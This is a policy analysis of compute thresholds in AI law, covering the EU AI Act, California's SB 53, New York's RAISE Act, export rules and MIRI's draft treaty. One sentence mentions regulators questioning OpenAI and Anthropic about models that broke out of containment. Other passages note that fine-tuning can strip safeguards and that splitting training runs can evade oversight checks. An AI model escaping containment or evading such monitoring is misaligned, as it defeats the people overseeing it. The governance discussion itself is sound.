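Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and some developers of closed models let customers do so too. The guidelines have to decide when such a customer becomes responsible for the result. They use a relative threshold. The company that modifies a model normally becomes its legal provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original:

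M > N / 3

N is the number of operations used to train the original model, and M is the number used to modify it. The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more operations. Under a fixed threshold, a company that modified a large model and a small one in the same way could become responsible for only the large one.

A model called s1, which a Stanford-led team released in early 2025, shows how the rule works. The team started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.5 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that training took 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or about 1.2 × 10^24. The team trained the model further on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.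 At their full nominal speed, these chips could perform at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations in that time. That is about 1/47,000 of the threshold, so the team would not have become the model's provider.

Yet the modified model scored 50% on the same mathematics competition, up from 27%, and 57% when the team also made it reason for longer. These scores come from only 30 problems. The training probably drew out ability that Qwen already had, so the original count of 3.5 × 10^24 is still somewhat informative about s1. But the size of the modification is almost no guide to how much it changed the model's score.

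A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. If a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, but the company does not normally become the provider because it added less than a third of the original compute.

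The Commission says that few modifications may meet the one-third test at present and that the test is mainly meant for the future. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, one of which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and any further training above 10^23. The s1 modification used about 1/4,000 of the 10^23 limit. A limit low enough to cover it would apply to almost everyone who adapts a model, including students with a few rented chips.

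Modifying a model can remove its safeguards as well as add skills. Ansari finds that further training defeats the controls built into a model, though a company that hosts the model can still apply controls of its own.

### Training spread across many sites

Biden's order applied its threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations a second, to each data centre separately. If a developer had linked four data centres that could each perform 3 × 10^19, none would have reached the threshold, but together they could have performed 10^26 operations in less than ten days. The developer would still have had to report the model, because the 10^26 threshold for models did not depend on where the chips were. The EU's count does not depend on location either. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity in use, and adds up the results.

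Large developers already train models across several clusters. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 because no single cluster had enough computing power, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said, according to Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*. The company needed more chips than one site had, and there is no sign that it was avoiding a rule. The greater concern in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* is other actors. Officials had proposed that data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power for a large training run. A customer could avoid the check by splitting the run among several facilities and staying below the limit at each. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies partly addresses this by counting linked data centres together.

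A count of total operations is useful only if the developer reports it honestly. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU and American rules relied on developers' own figures and that neither government had a technical way to check them. Software that analyses a cluster's power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work, and it is less accurate when a run is spread over several providers.

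Spreading a training run across machines with many small, unrelated owners is much harder than linking a few large sites, because ordinary internet connections are slow. In 2024, volunteers on three continents trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. This took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the EU threshold. Reinforcement learning suits such networks better, because each machine can generate attempts on its own and exchange data less often. In 2025, INTELLECT-1's developer used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites as an example of globally decentralised training.

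### Do the best models still come from the most compute?

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that frontier AI laws depend on the failing assumption that models improve predictably through pre-training on ever more text, which is so expensive that regulators only have to watch a few companies. By January 2025, several of those companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. Useful text is also limited. One estimate puts the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already used around 15 trillion. If developers keep making progress by other means, more companies could reach the frontier, and a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP would lose its effect just as the risk grew.

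One reply is that pre-training never stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow uses eight Llama 3 models of different sizes, released by Meta within eight months, to estimate how much test scores should rise with more pre-training. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training, did at least as well as that trend predicts. On this account, developers turned to other methods because those were cheaper. But even if pre-training still works, a threshold based on it will miss the same capability when developers get it more cheaply in another way.

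In 2025, a larger single training run did not always produce a more capable model. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index that year after a smaller run. Epoch AI also found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models had used less than three times its training compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of them, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably covered them.

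The reply holds up much better when applied to companies. Epoch AI lists six record scores on its index from November 2025 to June 2026, and all six belong to Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, which are among the best-resourced developers in the world. OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of all AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Developers with smaller budgets have come close but not caught up. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1's mid-2025 version and Kimi K2 each took 100 to 200 times less pre-training than GPT-4.5, and neither model led Epoch AI's index.

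Caputo seems to be right about the count for a single model, but the wider field of frontier developers he expected has not appeared yet. A company's total computing is now a better indicator of who will build the next leading model than the size of any one training run. The AI Act does not measure that total, and the guidelines exclude much of it. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Under the guidelines, experiments that only teach the staff something do not count. A company's total is also easier for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five leading developers, including OpenAI, whose latest flagship model has no public estimate of its training compute.

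## How lawmakers have tried to keep thresholds current, 2025–2026

A law can let officials amend its threshold, add a second test that stays meaningful for longer, or tie the threshold to something that changes. The European Union lets officials amend its threshold, while California and New York have added a test of the developer's revenue. In January 2025 the United States published an export limit that would have risen as the best downloadable models improved, but never enforced it. A draft treaty from later that year includes a limit on training that is meant to fall over time.

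### The Commission's power to change 10^25

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do so through a *delegated act*, which changes a detail of a law without passing a new one. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object. Either can extend this by three months, and the act takes effect early if both say they won't object.

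That is fast enough to keep a well-chosen threshold current. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 in three months and 1.7 to 2.4 in six. So far, though, the Commission has spent much longer than that deciding whether to act.

By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France had an obvious interest, since Epoch AI had estimated that the French developer Mistral AI used about twice the threshold amount of compute to train its 2024 model Mistral Large 2. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported revising the threshold, along with a mechanism for rebutting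 the presumption of systemic risk. The Act already had such a mechanism, so he presumably wanted an easier or clearer one. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

In October 2025 the Commission's science service published an outside study, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla. It recommends reviewing the threshold at regular intervals, with regulators and expert groups assessing it between reviews. The Act sets no deadlines for these reviews.

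An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had asked for one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while staying predictable for companies.

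The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but none of the 43 amendments changed the threshold or the criteria for systemic risk. They mainly gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July, still gives the threshold as 10^25. The Commission had wanted to handle the threshold separately, so leaving it out of the amendments was not a decision to keep it.

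The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). If the median forecast of 77 models above the threshold by the end of 2026 is right, there will be about two models per staff member. The July amendments also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for many products that companies build on their own models. They include a promise of "adequate resources" for the office but no specific sum.

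As of December 2026 the threshold still seems to be 10^25, and there is no sign that the Commission has adopted a delegated act. An act adopted this month would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling at the same rates, by a factor of 6 or 3 a year, a capability that took 10^25 operations when France and Germany's request became public 17 months ago would now need about 8 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^24.

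Raising the threshold to 10^26, as requested, would ease the burden on Mistral and the Commission's evaluators, but it would also end the presumption of systemic risk for most of the best models released between 2023 and 2025, which used less than about 6 × 10^25. Lowering it to 10^24 would cover many capable open-weight models, along with a great many others. The Act's wording favours raising the number, because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. A higher threshold would better identify which developers are at the frontier, but it would be a less reliable guide to a model's capabilities.

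### Adding and removing single models

The Commission can also leave the number alone and correct its results for particular models.

| Route | Who starts it | What it changes | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The Commission | The threshold for everyone | Up to six months for objections |
| Designation | The Commission, or its scientific panel through an alert | Adds one model | Any time, once there is evidence |
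| Rebuttal | The developer, when it notifies the Commission | Removes one model | Can begin before training ends |
| Reassessment | The developer of a designated model | May remove that model | At least six months after designation |

*Designation* addresses under-inclusion by letting the Commission place a model below 10^25 under the same duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the amount of training data, test results, how autonomously the model can act and how many people use it. One criterion is itself a size threshold, because the Act presumes a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

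Officials can count a model's users to identify harms that hardly depend on training compute. For example, a small model's mild bias does little damage in one office but matters more if thousands of employers use the model to sort job applications. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission's science service, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model so that officials can apply this criterion.

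The Commission's scientific panel can start the process by alerting the AI Office to a risky model, and also advises on classification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, and their specialities include measuring compute, according to the European Commission. The panel might examine a model like Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train but was only months behind the leading closed models in cyber skills.

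However, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if someone notices it first. The developer has no duty to announce such a model, and most of the evidence for designation appears after release, when people may already have copied an open-weight model thousands of times. The February priority list also put the criteria for systemic risk among the matters to set aside, so the Commission was giving less attention to the tool that could make a higher threshold safer. There seems to be no official record so far of the Commission designating a model below the threshold.

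*Rebuttal* deals with over-inclusion. According to PPC Land, a developer's notice to the Commission must include its estimate of the training compute and how it calculated that estimate. The developer can also argue in the notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says that the developer bears the burden of proof and that the notice may be due before training is complete. If it is, the developer has to base its argument on forecasts about the finished model.

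As training gets cheaper, more developers will have a good case for rebuttal. Suppose a company spends $5 million in 2027 on a run just above 10^25 operations, and the resulting model is weaker than ones anybody can download. That model would probably not match the most advanced ones, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires. But the Act treats rebuttal as an exception, and an office that has to consider dozens of such cases a year is in effect revising its threshold case by case. The Commission's reading of the Act is also not final. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

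Both routes take up the time of the same small staff, and recent enforcement has focused on other matters. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, one set about the safety and security of models and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The scientific panel contributed questions for requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of containment. At its November meeting the panel discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which does not mention the threshold. The exact threshold matters little for companies as prominent as OpenAI and Anthropic, because nobody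 doubts that they are covered.

### A revenue test beside the compute test

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law sets two levels of requirements. A "frontier developer", which is one that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A "large frontier developer", whose revenue also exceeded $500 million the year before, must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

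New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, started with a different test. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and a frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. As with SB 1047, cheaper chips would soon have let $100 million buy more than 10^26 operations, so only the dollar amount would have mattered. The act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing had cost more than $5 million. At late-2026 prices, $5 million buys roughly 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 operations, so that clause would have covered some models below 10^26 operations.

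Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's. The final version replaces the threshold of $100 million in computing costs with one of $500 million in revenue and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also uses developer revenue.

Revenue measures what customers pay a company for everything it sells, so it does not fall with the price of computing. If chips become twice as cheap, the cost of a 10^26 run halves, but the developer's revenue may not change. Inflation erodes a revenue threshold slowly. At 3% a year, a $500 million threshold loses half its real value in about 23 years, while the cost of a fixed number of operations halves in 21 months at the recent rate of improvement in chips.

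Revenue is also easy to check because auditors and tax authorities already examine companies' accounts, whereas no outside body routinely audits a count of operations. But revenue figures arrive late, so a company that releases its first product in January and earns $3 billion by December does not count as large until the following year.

Developers with rich investors and few customers are the most likely to fall below the revenue threshold. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product for sale. A training run of 10^26 operations would cost $26 million to $110 million at the end of 2026, so $3 billion would pay for at least 27 of them. If such a company trained a model that large, it would have the duties of an ordinary frontier developer but would not have to publish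 a safety framework. A government laboratory or a non-profit could be in the same position.

California's law narrows the gap by counting affiliates' revenue along with the developer's own. In mid-2025, while xAI was training Grok 4, the largest publicly known training run, press reports put the company's expected revenue for the year at about $500 million, right at the threshold. Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, whose revenue was far higher, and the law adds the two together.

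A larger weakness is that the revenue test applies only to companies that have met the compute test. A developer whose best model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train is not a frontier developer under California's law, however much it earns. Even a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations owes most of the duties only for models above that number. The revenue test therefore spares small companies as the compute threshold becomes cheaper to reach, but it does nothing about dangerous models below that threshold.

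SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether the law applies. Heim and Koessler gave much the same reasons for using compute, so the department may find it hard to recommend anything very different from a compute threshold. It can only advise the legislature, and California bills normally take effect in the January after they pass, so a change recommended in January 2027 would usually apply from January 2028.

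### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a June 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that a company's main regulatory duties should depend on the company's characteristics rather than on whether one of its models passed a certain size. Financial regulators already treat large banks this way, examining how the whole bank manages risk as well as the products it sells.

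They argue in part that a company's conduct can be dangerous even if no single training run stands out. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, lose algorithmic secrets to a spy, or reward staff for skipping safety tests. Technical change strengthens this argument, because developers now spread their effort over reinforcement learning, distillation and inference, which is making the boundaries of "a model" less clear.

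They suggest annual spending on AI research and development on the order of $1 billion as a trigger. This would cover a start-up such as Safe Superintelligence, even without customers, if it spent its investors' money quickly enough. It also fits evidence from 2025 and 2026 that a company's total resources are a better predictor of who will build the next leading model than the size of a single training run.

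California's working group warned that company-based rules may miss key players, and the number of capable models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP gives that warning some support. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that company-based rules should replace every other kind. A regulator could supervise the biggest spenders as companies and test particular models from anyone else, but it would still need a threshold, or a group like the EU's panel, to identify those models.

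Spending also ages in a way that revenue does not. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, what a company can do with a fixed computing budget grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year. After three years, a company that stays just below the spending limit could match work that would originally have cost nearly 90 times as much. (This overstates the effect, because much of a research budget goes on salaries.)

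Another problem is deciding which research counts. An online retailer may employ thousands of engineers who improve its recommendations, and a chip designer may do AI research that never produces a large language model. Accountants can tell a regulator what a company spent on research but not how much of it was "frontier" research. The law would have to define that term, and a company near the limit would have an incentive to relabel projects.

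### Numbers that move by themselves

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to avoid having to update its threshold repeatedly. The rule would have required a licence to export the trained parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Once open-weight models passed 10^26 operations, the effective threshold would have risen with them.

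The exemption was a form of foreign availability built into the limit. Denying someone a model achieves little if they can download a better one for free. In the 1990s an official had to make that argument and persuade colleagues, and GAO found that the agencies often skipped the evidence. Under the 2025 rule, the release of a better open-weight model would have been enough to trigger the exemption.

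At first the exemption would have had no effect, because the largest well-documented open-weight run at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the fixed limit. Later releases would have made it matter whether "powerful" meant training compute or test scores. The best Chinese open-weight models of 2025 scored much higher than Llama 3.1 but used less training compute, so they would not have moved a limit based on compute. A limit based on scores would track the capabilities of the models people can actually download, but exporters and officials would have to agree on which tests to use.

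A self-adjusting limit also lets whoever publishes the best open model set the limit. If a Chinese company released that model, US controls would automatically stop applying to comparable American models. This makes sense if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because those abilities would already have spread. It is less attractive to a government that wants to slow open releases, since the rule gives it no way to do so.

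BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, that it would not enforce it, so the rule was never tested. BIS objected mainly to the rule's worldwide chip quotas, which it said would have burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries. We can therefore learn little from its decision about whether a moving limit works. No binding federal threshold for training runs seems to have replaced this one or the one in President Biden's order.

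Another self-adjusting design would set the threshold at a fraction of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that this would keep the number of new models a regulator sees each year roughly steady. But setting the threshold requires knowing the size of the largest run, and developers have become more secretive. A regulator that receives confidential notices could use them, but companies could not then check the figure themselves.

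A single developer could also change the threshold for everyone. If the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run, and Grok 4 is the largest, the threshold is 5 × 10^25 operations. If one company then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, about the size of Grok 4. Every smaller model, including the company's own, would no longer be covered, even though none of them has become safer. A regulator could reduce this problem by using the median of the largest runs from each of the five biggest developers, which one unusual run would hardly change. It could also announce the threshold once a year, so that a developer knows before training begins whether its model will be covered.

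An *efficiency-adjusted* threshold moves down instead. It starts at T operations and falls as methods improve, so that after t years it stands at:

T / a^t

Here a is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. The formula keeps the threshold at a fixed level of capability, whereas a threshold set as a fraction of the largest run follows the leading developers. The table shows how each rule would have changed a threshold of 10^25 operations between mid-2024 and the end of 2026. In mid-2024, 10^25 was about a fifth of the largest publicly known run.

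| Rule | Threshold at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10^25 |
| A fifth of the largest publicly known run | 10^26 |
| A fifth of the largest run, had that run grown fivefold a year since mid-2024 | 5.6 × 10^26 |
| Efficiency-adjusted, at 3 a year | 6.4 × 10^23 |
| Efficiency-adjusted, at 6 a year | 1.1 × 10^23 |

Errors in *a*, the yearly factor for gains in algorithmic efficiency, compound. After five years, a threshold divided by 6 each year is 32 times lower than one divided by 3, and published estimates of *a* differ by more than those two values do. Governments can link a tax allowance or a fine to inflation because statistical offices measure consumer prices every month by an agreed method. No official body does this for algorithmic efficiency. A legislature could create one, but that body would have to rely on test scores that developers have reasons to influence and on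 training methods that they keep secret.

A regulator could avoid using one rate for the whole industry by asking each developer how efficient its methods are. A company with better methods would then have to report at a lower number of operations. But this would give the company a reason to understate its progress, and the regulator would find that hard to check. That seems like a lot of effort to decide who has to report.

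### A ceiling meant to fall

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025, makes the most ambitious use of thresholds. It would begin with the United States and China and ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 could go ahead under monitoring, and developers could use up to 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. Owners would have to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

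If a reporting threshold is somewhat too high, the regulator loses some information, but a ceiling that is too high defeats the purpose of the agreement, which is to stop anyone from building an AI system far more capable than humans until people know how to do it safely. The draft therefore lets the body that runs the agreement revise the numbers, on the assumption that they will have to fall as methods improve.

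It is also meant to slow efficiency gains. Signatories would ban research that makes training much more efficient or the agreement harder to verify. None of the other designs is meant to limit a, the rate that makes a compute threshold go out of date. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a ceiling that followed a fixed capability would have to drop from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 operations in five years. At their nominal speed, 16 H100s can perform that many in three days, so the agreement would have to regulate very small groups of chips. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.7 a year instead, the ceiling would take about ten years to fall that far.

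Inspectors would check compliance by tracking chips and how their owners use them. The limit of 16 H100s would soon need attention. By the speed measure in American export rules, two of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which came out in 2026, have more computing power than 16 H100s. The rule would still cover them because the draft counts H100 equivalents rather than chips, but it would also cover anyone with about 38 of Nvidia's best gaming cards. As hardware improves, the limit would apply to more and more ordinary owners unless the agreement raised it, which would allow more hidden computing.

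The research ban is the easiest part to attack. Efficient training methods are ideas that people can share across borders, and inspectors cannot count them as they count chips. In the United States, a law against publishing them would probably face a free-speech challenge. The forbidden research would also be hard to define, because the same technique can make a medical model cheaper to train and a dangerous one easier to build. Critics can also point out that 10^24 is below the training compute of many models already in use, so the ceiling would stop developers from building ordinary replacements for them, while anyone could keep running the open-weight ones.

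MIRI's team believes the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but accepts that further advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not exist. These problems are connected because with each year of delay, the ceiling would have to start lower and inspectors would have to monitor smaller machines.
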